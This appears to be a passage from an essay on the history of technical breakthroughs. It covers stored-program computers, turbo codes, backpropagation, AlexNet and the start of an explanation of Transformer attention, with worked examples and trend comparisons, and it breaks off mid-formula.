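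Builders in the 1940s adopted some of these without the others. The converted ENIAC had the new kind of code but kept all its valves. ARC, a British machine, had the code and the architecture but used relays, electromechanical switches much slower than valves. Alan Turing's design for the National Physical Laboratory near London had the hardware and much of the architecture but used a different form of instruction.

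Some historians would keep a single dividing line but draw it elsewhere. In a 2012 message to a historians' mailing list, Brian Randell recalled that the 1945 report did not let a program operate freely on its own instructions, while Turing's proposal of the same year did. He saw this ability as the last step needed for full generality. Haigh and colleagues reply that programmers soon had little need to alter instructions in a calculation, because the Manchester Mark 1 introduced a register that changed addresses for them. Randell's point is stronger for programs that handle other programs. A computer that loads its own software has to write instructions into its memory, which the converted ENIAC could not do because its programs were set on knobs.

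Haigh and colleagues also stress that memory was the hardest problem for computer builders in the late 1940s, and that most of the saving in valves came from replacing ENIAC's accumulators. Eckert also pointed to memory in a 1946 lecture, saying that a larger and cheaper one left no reason to keep the program separate from the data. Sharing one memory also spared the designer from guessing how much space the program and data would each need, which varied from problem to problem. Williams and colleagues gave this reason too. Contemporaries treated the Baby's working memory as sensational news, while other computer groups took little notice of ENIAC's conversion two months earlier.

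Cheap memory does not explain everything, because the converted ENIAC became much easier to program without any new memory. The Army ordered a 1,000-digit delay line for the ENIAC, but it arrived in May 1949 and never worked. In the original ENIAC, a working delay line would have relieved the shortage of storage, but operators would still have had to program the machine by plugging cables. A better part alone would not have given the same gain, so the delay line counts as a new component and central control as the architectural change. A practical computer needed both, because a program in memory is of little use if the memory holds only 200 digits.

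### What people expected

The people closest to these machines predicted their general features well. In 1949 the mathematician Douglas Hartree wrote that future computers would be smaller and simpler than ENIAC, with thousands of valves instead of tens of thousands, and easier to program. EDSAC had 3,000 valves, and the National Physical Laboratory's Pilot ACE had only 800. Hartree also expected future computers to be faster, and they eventually were, but EDSAC took more than seven times as long as the original ENIAC to add two numbers.

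Turing best foresaw what stored-program computers could do. In 1936 he had described an imaginary "universal machine" that could do any calculation if it had the right instructions on a paper tape. At the end of 1945 he finished *Proposed Electronic Calculator*, a plan for a computer called ACE. It included circuit designs, sample programs and a cost estimate, whereas von Neumann's report had little on electronics or programming, according to *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*. Turing wrote that ACE could switch from calculating the energy levels of a neon atom to solving a problem in abstract algebra without any internal changes. He thought it could play rather bad chess and might show intelligence if people accepted occasional serious mistakes. In 1947 he called such computers "practical versions of the universal machine", according to an abstract of his *Notes on memory (1945)*.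 Few of the people building them made that connection before 1950.

Most others were thinking of scientific uses. In *The design of a practical high-speed computing machine. The EDSAC* (1948), Wilkes expected a far-reaching effect on "certain fields of scientific research", for example on problems whose equations people could write down but not solve by hand.

The designers were much less prepared for software. Von Neumann's report hardly discussed programming, and his design had no conditional jump instruction, so a program would have had to rewrite one of its own addresses each time it made a choice. The machines actually built added the instruction almost at once. Mauchly foresaw more in 1947, when he described building long programs from short, reusable sequences. According to the University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers*, people first saw the benefit of a program altering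 itself and recognised the wider possibilities only later. The Cambridge group found one of these early. EDSAC had 31 words of permanent instructions that read another program from tape and placed it in memory, and its users went on to build the first library of subroutines. By the mid-1950s programmers seldom wrote a machine's own instruction codes by hand, because the computer did much of that work.

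## Turbo codes, 1993

In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories proved how little signal power a radio link needs to carry data almost without errors. Watt had no comparable way to calculate how much a steam engine could be improved. For 45 years after Shannon's proof, practical radio links used about twice the minimum power or more. In 1993 three researchers in Brittany published turbo codes, which needed only about 20% more than the minimum.

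### Shannon's limit

Noise on a radio link makes the receiver read some 0s as 1s and some 1s as 0s. A stronger signal or a repeated message reduces the errors, but the first takes more power and the second more time. An error-correcting code adds check bits that the transmitter calculates from the data. In the simplest scheme, one check bit follows every seven data bits and makes the number of 1s even. If noise flips one of the eight bits, the receiver counts an odd number of 1s and detects an error, but it can't identify the flipped bit. With more check bits, it can find the error and correct it. The data and check bits together form a codeword.

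Shannon showed that every channel has a capacity, a highest rate for reliable communication:

C = W × log₂(1 + P/N)

Here C is in bits per second, W is the bandwidth in hertz, P is the signal power and N is the noise power. Codes exist that make errors as rare as desired at any rate below C, but not at rates above it. When P equals N, the channel can carry one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth.

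Engineers state power ratios in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Thus 3 dB is a factor of two, 10 dB is a factor of ten, and 1 dB is an increase of about 26%. They rate a code by the energy it needs per data bit, relative to the noise. For a code that sends one check bit per data bit, Shannon's minimum is 0 dB. A link with no code needs 9.6 dB for an error rate of one bit in 100,000, according to Costello and Forney's history of the field, *Channel Coding* (2006).

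### Why the last few decibels looked out of reach

Shannon's proof relied on very long codewords chosen at random, and it gave no practical way to decode them. A receiver that compares the signal with every possible codeword has to make 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) comparisons for a block of 1,000 data bits.

Engineers therefore used codes with more structure. The standard that NASA adopted in the 1970s, and used for the Voyager probes, relied mainly on a convolutional code, in which each check bit depends on the last few data bits. NASA's encoder stored six bits, so it had 64 possible states, and the decoder's work grew in proportion to the number of states. The whole system was about 2.5 dB from the limit, meaning it used 1.8 times the minimum power. *Closing In on the Perfect Code* (Guizzo, 2004) puts the usual gap for ordinary systems at about 3.5 dB, a factor of 2.2. Storing more bits would have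 narrowed the gap, but *Convolutional turbo codes*, a textbook chapter, estimates that most applications would need 30 or 40 bits, which means more than a billion states.

Another method, sequential decoding, follows one likely message at a time and backtracks when the signal stops matching. Arıkan (2015) explains in *On the Origin of Polar Coding* that its average work per bit stays modest up to a "cutoff rate" somewhat below capacity and becomes infeasible beyond it. Burr recounts in *Turbo-codes* that some engineers came to treat this rate as the practical limit for every code. Experience gave this belief some support, since Arıkan's formula puts the cutoff for a code with NASA's proportion of check bits at about 2.3 dB, almost exactly what NASA's code needed.

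Researchers had no good theoretical reason to think this barrier was absolute. In 1966 David Forney had shown that two codes in series could work at any rate up to Shannon's limit, with decoding effort that grew only polynomially with code length. But nobody had made such a scheme practical near the limit. At a 1971 workshop in Florida, one researcher gave a talk that colleagues remember as "coding is dead", and by the late 1970s some others had also concluded that the search was hopeless.

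After the Galileo probe's main antenna failed to open, NASA reprogrammed the probe around 1992 with a code that needed only 0.8 dB. No earlier code had come closer to the limit, and none did until turbo codes. The receiver fed its most reliable results back to an earlier decoding stage for another attempt. But the code sent at least six bits for every data bit, and its main decoder had 16,384 states. The limit is lower with that many check bits, so the gap was still about 2 dB.

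### Two encoders and a shuffler

Claude Berrou taught chip design at an engineering school in Brest, where his colleague Alain Glavieux suggested building a chip for a new kind of decoder that reported how reliable each of its decisions was. Another researcher had described such a decoder as a kind of amplifier that raises the signal relative to the noise. Amplifiers commonly feed part of their output back to the input, and Berrou wondered whether a decoder could do the same.

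The design that Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima, in *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*, presented in 1993 has a simple transmitter:

1. A block of 65,536 data bits enters the first encoder, a convolutional encoder with 16 states, which calculates check bits.
2. An interleaver, or shuffler, writes the same data into a 256 × 256 square row by row and reads it out in a fixed but random-looking order.
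3. A second, identical encoder calculates check bits from the shuffled data.
4. The transmitter sends the data once, with check bits taken alternately from the two encoders, so that there is one check bit per data bit.

Convolutional decoders perform poorly when several errors fall close together. The shuffler spreads those errors apart before they reach the other decoder. It also makes the combined code behave more like Shannon's long random codes, while each decoder still has only 16 states to track.

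At the receiver, each decoder works on the data and its own set of check bits. For every data bit, it computes the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the bit is 1 to the probability that it is 0. A positive value means 1, a negative value means 0, and a value farther from zero means greater confidence. Each decoder then sends the other only the part of its estimate derived from its own check bits, called extrinsic information, which the other uses as extra evidence before returning its own. If a decoder sent its whole estimate, the same evidence would come back a round later and be counted twice.

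### A small example

Sklar (2018), in *Fundamentals of Turbo Codes*, works through the exchange with four data bits, A, B, C and D, arranged in a square with A and B in the top row and C and D below. The transmitter sends A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 and D = 1, plus a check bit for each row and column, which is 1 if the two bits in that line differ. The bits differ in every line, so all four check bits are 1. The rows and columns take the place of a turbo code's two orderings, and one decoder handles each.

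After noise, the estimates for A, B, C and D are 1.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. All are positive, so a receiver without a code would read four 1s and get B and C wrong. The estimates are 2.5 and 2.0 for the row check bits, and 6.0 and 1.0 for the column check bits.

The row decoder starts with B. The check bit is probably 1, so B probably differs from A. Since A is probably 1, this is evidence that B is 0. A common approximation sets the strength of that evidence to the smaller of the two estimates involved, 1.5 for A and 2.5 for the check bit. The decoder adds −1.5 to the estimate for B, which moves from 0.1 to −1.4. The evidence about C is weaker because the estimate for its neighbour D is only 0.3, so the estimate for C moves from 0.2 to −0.1.

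The column decoder then uses the improved estimates. C shares a column with A, which is now 1.4, so the decoder adds −1.4 to C, bringing it to −1.5. In the second round, each decoder removes its own earlier contributions and recalculates them from the other decoder's latest ones.

| Bit | Sent | Received | After rows | After columns | After second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
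| B | 0 | 0.1 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| D | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The row step already gives every bit the right sign, but the estimates for C and D are only slightly better than chance. The later steps make all four estimates reliable. Guizzo reports that Berrou compared the process to a crossword, in which solving the rows helps to solve the columns.

### The result, and how large the jump was

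Berrou and Glavieux ran their first simulations in 1991. In the published version, about eight million simulated bits went through 18 rounds of decoding, and fewer than one in 100,000 came out wrong at 0.7 dB. That is 0.7 dB above Shannon's limit of 0 dB. Many accounts give the gap as 0.5 dB because they measure from the minimum for a transmitter that uses only two signal levels, which is about 0.2 dB. A gap of 0.7 dB means using 17% more power than the minimum, and a gap of 0.5 dB means using 12% more.

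The table compares schemes at that error rate. The minimum differs between rows because it depends on the proportion of check bits.

| Scheme | Energy needed per bit (dB) | Gap to the limit (dB) | Power relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 9.6 | 7.8 | 6.0 times |
| Mariner probes' code, 1969 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 times |
| NASA standard, 1977 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 times |

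The turbo code needed 1.6 dB less power than NASA's standard, a saving of 31%, and Costello and Forney judge its decoding about equally complex. It needed about 3 dB less than ordinary systems, or half the power.

The gain was large for one step, but it was not ahead of the older trend. Between 1969 and 1977, the energy that deep-space codes needed fell by 3.5 dB. At that pace, the next 1.6 dB would have taken less than four years, but it took sixteen. By AI Impacts' formula, the turbo code arrived about twelve years late. The gain looks like a sharp jump only when compared with the slow progress in the years just before it.

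Once the error rate falls below about one in 100,000, turbo codes improve much more slowly as power rises, because a few of their codewords are very similar and easy to confuse. Long blocks and repeated decoding also cause delay. Japan's third-generation mobile phones used turbo codes for pictures and e-mail but kept convolutional codes for speech.

Turbo codes were an architectural change in Henderson and Clark's sense. Convolutional codes dated from 1955, the decoding algorithm that Berrou and his colleagues adapted dated from 1974, and engineers had been combining and shuffling codes for decades. Berrou and Glavieux later described their invention as existing bricks that nobody had put together this way before.

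### Disbelief, then adoption

Neither Berrou nor Glavieux had a doctorate, and coding theorists did not know them. In 1992, according to Burr, referees had rejected a paper with similar results as too good to be true. When the 1993 paper appeared at a conference in Geneva, many experts assumed it contained a 3 dB error, and some did not bother to read it. Berrou had also doubted the results, and had spent the months after the first simulations looking for mistakes in the program. Within a year several laboratories had reproduced the results.

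Turbo codes took about two years to go from simulation to publication. Berrou (2003), in *The ten-year-old turbo codes are entering into service*, dates their practical service to about ten years after publication. Europe's SMART-1, the first space probe launched with turbo codes, left in September 2003.

### The codes that Gallager had already invented

There was a practical route to the limit before turbo codes. By 1960, Robert Gallager, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had devised low-density parity-check codes, in which each check covers only a few bits and each bit belongs to only a few checks. The decoder passes probabilities back and forth between bits and checks, much as in the example above, and the work per bit in each round does not grow with block length.

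In *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, Gallager (1963) wrote that the main obstacle to using Shannon's theorem was the equipment and computing time needed for decoding, and he proposed these codes as a way around it. But he could not show how good they were. He had so little computer time for his IBM 7090 simulations that he tested only channels noisy enough to cause decoding errors more than once in 10,000 attempts. He thought further mathematical analysis would probably be fruitless and called for experiments.

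Hardly anyone used Gallager's decoding method for 30 years. Codex, a company founded in 1962 partly to exploit his work, never seriously considered building the decoder. In 1981 Michael Tanner generalised the codes and pointed out that their decoders would suit chips with many circuits working in parallel, but researchers largely forgot his paper too.

Forney says that in the 1960s and 1970s the codes were far too complicated for the available technology. Costello and Forney find the codes' later neglect harder to explain. Computing became vastly cheaper, so at some point complexity stopped being the obstacle, but nobody went back to check. The same pattern appears in the history of backpropagation. David MacKay at Cambridge and Daniel Spielman at MIT, neither of whom had a background in coding, independently rediscovered codes of this kind shortly after the turbo code paper.

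Other researchers then improved Gallager's design with a single change, letting some bits take part in many more checks than others. One such code, with blocks of ten million bits, came within 0.04 dB of the limit, so it needed about 1% more signal power than the minimum.

### What Shannon's theorem could predict

In 1990 an engineer could have calculated that any future code would save at most 2.5 dB of power on a link with NASA's standard code, and at most about 3.5 dB on a typical system. Shannon's theorem did not guarantee that a practical code would get close to this limit. A jump of this size could also happen only once, because after 1993 no invention could reduce the power needed for the same job by more than about another 15%.

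No one could tell from Shannon's theorem when practical codes would approach channel capacity. In 1971 a specialist could argue that coding theory was finished, although Gallager's low-density parity-check codes had been published eight years earlier.

Shannon's proof used long random codes, which gave only a hint about the form a good code should take. A few theorists argued for codes that resembled random ones, including Gérard Battail, whose work inspired Berrou and Glavieux. Most of the field looked instead for codes in which even the two most similar codewords differed in many places, a measure on which turbo codes do poorly.

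Erdal Arıkan later found another route to Shannon's capacity while trying to raise the cutoff rate for sequential decoders. His polar codes combine many uses of a channel and split them into better and worse ones. This raised the cutoff rate all the way to capacity, and the sequential decoder turned out to be unnecessary.

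## Backpropagation, 1970 to 2012

Backpropagation is the method for finding each weight's share of an error. Like Gallager's codes, it existed for years before the people who most needed it took it up. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, worked out the general method in 1970. Neural network researchers adopted it after 1986, and in 2012 a team used it to train AlexNet, a network that won an image recognition contest by a wide margin.

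### The problem of hidden layers

The layers between a network's input and its output are called hidden layers. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a network whose output unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. The weights that feed the output unit are easy to train because every example includes the correct output. If the unit wrongly outputs "yes", the training rule lowers the weights of the inputs that were on.

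Training examples don't specify the correct activity for hidden units, so the training method has to determine when each one should be active. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) pointed out in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that this amounts to determining what the unit should represent.

Rosenblatt usually wired the first layer of a two-layer network at random, froze it, and trained only the second. According to the online history *Backstory of Backpropagation*, he also tried to train both layers in 1962 by passing errors back from the output. He had no exact way to divide an error among the hidden units, so he used rules of thumb. He also had to change the first layer much more slowly than the second to keep the system stable.

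### Working backwards through two weights

The chain rule of calculus gives an exact method. If changing one quantity changes a second, which changes a third, the effect of the first on the third is the effect of the first on the second multiplied by the effect of the second on the third.

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The first weight, w₁, connects the input to the hidden unit, and the second, w₂, connects the hidden unit to the output:

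a = w₁ × x

h = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a))

y = w₂ × h

E = ½ × (y − d)²

The second line converts the hidden unit's total, a, to a value h between 0 and 1. In the other lines, y is the output, d is the right answer and E is the error. If x is 2, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 2 and d is 1, the calculation, called the forward pass, gives a = 1, h = 0.731, y = 1.462 and E = 0.107.

The backward pass starts at the error and finds how strongly each earlier quantity affects it:

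1. The effect of y on E is y − d, which is 0.462.
2. A change in w₂ alters y by h times as much, so the effect of w₂ is 0.462 × 0.731, or 0.34.
3. A change in h alters y by w₂ times as much, so the effect of h is 0.462 × 2 = 0.924.
4. A change in a alters h by h × (1 − h), which is 0.197, so the effect of a is 0.924 × 0.197 = 0.182.
5. A change in w₁ alters a by x times as much, so the effect of w₁ is 0.182 × 2, or 0.36.

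A direct test confirms the last figure. Raising w₁ from 0.50 to 0.51 and running the network again increases E from 0.1068 to 0.1104, a rate of 0.36.

Both effects are positive, so lowering both weights reduces the error. Subtracting half of each effect gives new weights of about 0.32 and 1.83, and E falls from 0.107 to 0.020. Training repeats this step over many examples. In a larger network, a hidden unit usually feeds several units in the next layer, and its effect on the error is the sum of its effects through each of them. The method then moves back one layer and repeats the calculation.

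### The cost of a million weights

The direct test can also be used to train a network without calculus, but it takes a separate run for every weight, plus one with no change. For a network with a million weights, that is a million and one runs per training example. Backpropagation finds the effects of all the weights with one forward pass and one backward pass, because it reuses intermediate results. In the example, steps 2 and 3 both used the number from step 1.

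Walter Baur and Volker Strassen, two mathematicians in Zurich, proved a general limit on the cost. Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, considered any function that a computer can calculate by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing:

cost of the function and all its derivatives ≤ 4 × cost of the function

A derivative here is the effect of one input on the result. Computing the result and all its derivatives takes at most three times as many multiplications and divisions as computing the result alone. This limit does not depend on the number of inputs, so it is the same for ten weights as for ten billion.

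Each step of the forward calculation requires only a small, fixed amount of work in the backward pass. Suppose a step multiplies p by q to get r. The backward pass multiplies the effect of r by q to get this step's contribution to the effect of p, and by p to get its contribution to the effect of q, so the step takes three multiplications in total instead of one.

Neural networks also use functions such as exponentials, which the theorem does not cover directly. Kakade's lecture notes, *Auto-Differentiation and Computation Graphs*, give a version that includes them, with a factor of 5. The rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token falls within these limits, since the forward pass takes two and the backward pass takes four.

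The saving applies only when the calculation ends in a single number. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, shows that finding the effects on many separate outputs can multiply the computation by the number of outputs. Training avoids this by combining a network's mistakes into one loss. The method also uses a lot of memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. A program can save memory by storing only some of these results and recalculating the rest, but this takes extra computation.

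For a network of AlexNet's size, with 60 million weights, changing the weights one at a time takes roughly 20 million times as much compute as backpropagation. The factor grows with the size of the network, but nobody would have used the one-at-a-time method on a large network. Before backpropagation, researchers usually left the hidden layers untrained, and no amount of extra compute would have made up for that on tasks that needed the hidden layers to learn.

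### What Minsky and Papert wrote

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published the best-known criticism of Rosenblatt's machines, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. They mostly studied machines that train only one layer of weights. They proved, for example, that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece if each of its detectors sees only a small patch of the picture.

The proof uses four long figures that differ only at their ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. Suppose the weighted evidence for "one piece" adds up to −1 for the first figure and must be above 0 for a connected one. Each change must then add more than 1. Because no detector covers both ends, the effects of the two changes add, bringing the total above 1, so the perceptron wrongly calls the last figure connected.

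Minsky and Papert had no such proof about networks with many trained layers. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to these networks. They suspected the extension would be sterile, but they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. They also reported that perceptron experiments had generally been disappointing and that bigger machines had seldom done much better.

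Specialists must have known before Minsky and Papert's book that a single perceptron cannot compute "one or the other but not both", although a popular story says the book ended neural network research by showing this. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of on-off units could compute any logical expression. Researchers lacked a way to train such networks, and Minsky and Papert offered only a guess about this problem, which turned out to be wrong.

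Minsky did not accept that later work had refuted the book. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, he called it a "false rumor" that a different way of training could overcome the limits, and he complained that the rumour had stopped people from studying the limits of many-layered networks. He was right about the machines in his theorems, since no training method can find weights that do not exist, but backpropagation made it possible to train different machines.

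### A method found many times

Control engineers already used a similar calculation. To steer a rocket well, they had to know how each control setting affected its final position, and they worked this out backwards from the end of the flight. *Backpropagation*, an online course chapter, traces the idea to work by Arthur Bryson in 1961 and Stuart Dreyfus in 1962.

Linnainmaa found the method while studying rounding errors. A computer rounds the result of each step in a long calculation, and he wanted to know how much each rounding affected the final answer. This is mathematically the same as asking how much each weight affects the loss. He told Griewank that he thought of the method in a Copenhagen park in 1970. He described it in a master's thesis in Finnish and published some of the results in English only in 1976. He did not present it as an efficient way to compute derivatives, and it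 attracted little attention until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. By Griewank's account, Gerardi Ostrowski had used the same method to model chemical processes about five years before Linnainmaa.

Paul Werbos was the first to apply the method to neural networks, in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard. According to the *Backstory of Backpropagation*, he developed it in 1971 and failed to get it published until about 1982. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, reinvented it that year. David Parker and Yann LeCun also found versions independently, as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged. In 1987, after their paper had appeared, Griewank rediscovered the general method when a colleague challenged him to name a function whose derivatives would take much more computation than the function itself.

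The *Backstory of Backpropagation* offers some guesses about why neural network researchers of the 1960s missed the method, starting with bad luck. Another is that they modeled their units on real neurons, which people then believed either fire or stay silent. This would have been a serious obstacle, because backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly, and the output of an on-off unit does not change when its input changes slightly, except at the threshold. In the two-weight example, the 0.197 in step 4 would be zero, and so would the effect of w₁. Researchers also distrusted repeatedly taking small steps downhill, because the search might stop at a poor solution from which every small step made things worse.

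Discovering backpropagation earlier might not have helped much without better hardware. Readers debated this in the comments on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy*. One estimated that training TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program with a network of perhaps 20,000 weights, took about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. A special machine built from 1960s magnetic memory might have updated 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second, finishing the training in two or three days. A computer engineer replied that such hardware would have been too expensive, because a neural network needs all its weights for every answer, while an ordinary program reuses one small circuit. Nobody built the machine to test the estimate, which in any case applies to a network about 3,000 times smaller than AlexNet.

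### What the 1986 paper showed

Rumelhart and colleagues wrote a four-page paper with two small demonstrations. In the first, a network had to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical. A network with no hidden units cannot do this, because a single input provides no evidence about symmetry. A network with two hidden units learned the task after 1,425 passes through all 64 patterns.

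Training gave inputs in mirror-image positions equal and opposite weights, so a symmetrical row summed to zero and left both hidden units off. The three weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so only a symmetrical row could sum to zero. Any other row turned on one of the hidden units, which switched off the output.

The second network learned facts about two families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", it had to name the relative. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right. The input had a separate unit for each person and no information about nationality, age or ancestry. Yet one hidden unit learned to separate the English from the Italians, another represented a person's generation, and a third represented the branch of the family. Most of the units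 ignored nationality, so what the network learned about one family also helped it with the other.

Four test questions provide very little evidence, and the paper did not compare its method with others on a practical task. It was important because it showed that hidden units could develop useful features without anyone designing them. The team also reported that training very rarely stopped at a poor solution, and then only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few connections gave the search ways around these poor solutions. This was early evidence that larger networks might be easier to train, but few people acted on it for another two decades.

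In other experiments, the same researchers trained a network to distinguish a T from a C in any position and any of four orientations. Each hidden unit received input from a different 3 × 3 patch of the picture, but all the units shared the same weights, so a feature the network learned in one place worked everywhere. Convolutional networks, including AlexNet, use the same arrangement.

### Twenty-six years to AlexNet

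The 1986 paper made backpropagation popular. The method became one of the most studied and used ways of training networks, according to *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of methods for computing derivatives. By the 1990s, researchers had used it to build networks that read handwritten digits and played backgammon. But networks with many hidden layers remained hard to train.

One cause is visible in the two-weight example. Step 4 multiplied the effect on the error by 0.197, and for that kind of unit the multiplier is at most 0.25. The backward pass multiplies by such a number at every hidden layer. After seven hidden layers, the number in AlexNet, the effect shrinks by a factor of at least 16,384 unless large weights make up for it. When the effect shrinks this much, the first layers hardly learn.

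Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet with a different unit. It passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so the multiplier is 1 whenever the unit is on. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives faster training as the reason for choosing this unit. To keep the network's 60 million weights from memorising the training pictures, the team also switched off a random half of the units in the largest layers at each training step, so that no unit could rely too heavily on another.

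These changes would have achieved little without data. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, appeared in 2009. According to lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025), workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled more than three million pictures in two years. The contest based on ImageNet supplied 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories.

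The computing power came from graphics processors, chips developed for video games. Both passes of backpropagation consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a graphics processor does many of these multiplications at once. The Toronto team trained AlexNet on two gaming cards in under a week.

AlexNet therefore combined an old training method and an old arrangement of shared weights with new data, new hardware and some modest changes to the network. It came 42 years after Linnainmaa's thesis and 26 years after the 1986 paper, although digit readers had put backpropagation to practical use well before 2012. Turbo codes took about ten years to go from publication to service, but unlike AlexNet they did not need a million labeled photographs.

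### How far ahead of the trend AlexNet was

The ImageNet contest counted an answer as wrong if a program's five best guesses did not include the correct label. The lowest error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, and every other team's program got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* gives 15.3% for AlexNet, which is the error rate of a version also trained on extra pictures. In one comparison, the better human annotator got 5.1% wrong.

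In AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, the jump is three, four or six years of earlier progress, depending on the scale. The three scales are the error rate itself, its logarithm and its reciprocal (one divided by the error rate):

| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (percentage points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 |
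| Logarithm of the error rate, base 2 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

On the first scale, for example, 9.4 points is about four years of progress at 2.4 points a year, or three years after subtracting the one that had passed. AI Impacts considers the other two scales more plausible, since reducing an error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than reducing it from 50% to 49%. Using an error rate of 15.3% for AlexNet raises the three results to about three, five and seven years. By all of these calculations, AlexNet falls short of the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

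This is weak evidence that progress was smooth. The whole earlier trend consists of results from two contests, and AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner had had an error rate of 27.5%, less than two points worse, the yearly rate would have been 0.7 points and AlexNet would have been about 15 years ahead on the first scale. A longer record might show whether progress was smooth, but results from the Pascal VOC contest, which began in 2005, can't extend the trend because that contest used different pictures and categories.

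### Still in use in 2026

By late 2026 no other method had replaced backpropagation for training frontier models. Developers use it to train the largest language models, which descend from the Transformer. They also use it in reasoning training, where a model can be trained on the quality of its final answer instead of its error in predicting the next word. In 2022 Hinton proposed a method without a backward pass, but he tested it only on small problems, where it was somewhat slower than backpropagation.

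Backpropagation's efficiency helps explain why alternatives have struggled. A training step takes about three times as much compute as running the network once, and any method that learns from the network's mistakes has to run it at least once to find them. A more efficient way of calculating the same corrections could therefore save at most about two thirds of the compute. A larger gain would have to come from learning more from each example, or from reducing the memory and waiting time that the backward pass requires.

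## Attention and the Transformer, 2014 to 2020

By 2014, researchers were using backpropagation to train networks that translated whole sentences. These networks processed text one word at a time, which limited how much of a sentence they could retain and how quickly they could be trained. Attention, introduced in 2014, eased the memory problem. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, kept attention but stopped processing text word by word, so it could be trained faster.

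### Reading one word at a time

The leading networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its state, that summarises everything it has read so far. At each word it calculates a new state from the old one:

new state = f(old state, next word)

A long short-term memory (LSTM) network is a recurrent network with extra weights that control which parts of its state to keep and which to overwrite, so it retains information longer than a plain recurrent network does.

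In the translation systems of 2014, one recurrent network, the encoder, read the whole source sentence, and a second, the decoder, wrote the translation from the encoder's final state. That state had a fixed size, so if it held 1,000 numbers, a sentence of fifty words had to fit into the same space as a sentence of five.

A recurrent network also has to run its calculation in order. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that it cannot compute its third state before its second, and that the backward pass of backpropagation has the same restriction. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available, and much of a graphics processor's parallel capacity goes unused. Developers could use some of it by training on many sentences at once, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the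 Transformer, pointed out that memory limits this when the texts are long.

### Attention in 2014

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-size state was holding translation back. They let the decoder use every word of the source sentence at every step:

1. The encoder reads the sentence forwards and backwards, and keeps a separate list of numbers for each word.
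2. Before the decoder writes a word, a small network scores each source word for its relevance at that point.
3. A formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The decoder multiplies each list by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to choose the next word.

Backpropagation trained the scoring network along with the rest of the system, so nobody had to label which source words mattered. When the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, it matched "zone" to "Area", skipping "European" and "Economic", and then worked backwards through the phrase.

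Bahdanau and his co-authors trained networks with and without attention on the same 348 million words, for about five days each. They scored the translations with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a machine's translation shares with a human one and is usually given on a scale of 0 to 100. Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. Without attention, quality fell sharply as sentences got longer, while the better network with attention held up even at fifty words or more. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The network without attention translated that phrase with words that mean "depending on his state of health".

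Part of the gain may have come from reading the sentence backwards as well as forwards, which the plain network did not do. An older system, built from tables of phrases, still scored 33.3. The attention network overtook it only after longer training, and only on sentences without rare words. The encoder and decoder were still recurrent, so the calculation had to run in order.

### How the Transformer works

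Eight researchers at Google wrote "Attention Is All You Need" (2017). The paper credits one of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, with proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention, in which each word in a text draws on the others.

The network gives each word three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the word's current numbers by three tables of learned weights. The match between one word's query and another word's key sets how much the second word contributes to the first, and the value is what it contributes. Three steps produce new numbers for a word:

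score = (query · key) ÷ √d

weight = e^score ÷ (sum of e^score over all the words)

new numbers = sum of (weight × value) over all the words

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results, and d is the length of those lists. The second step is softmax again. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked in tables Q, K and V, the whole calculation is one line:

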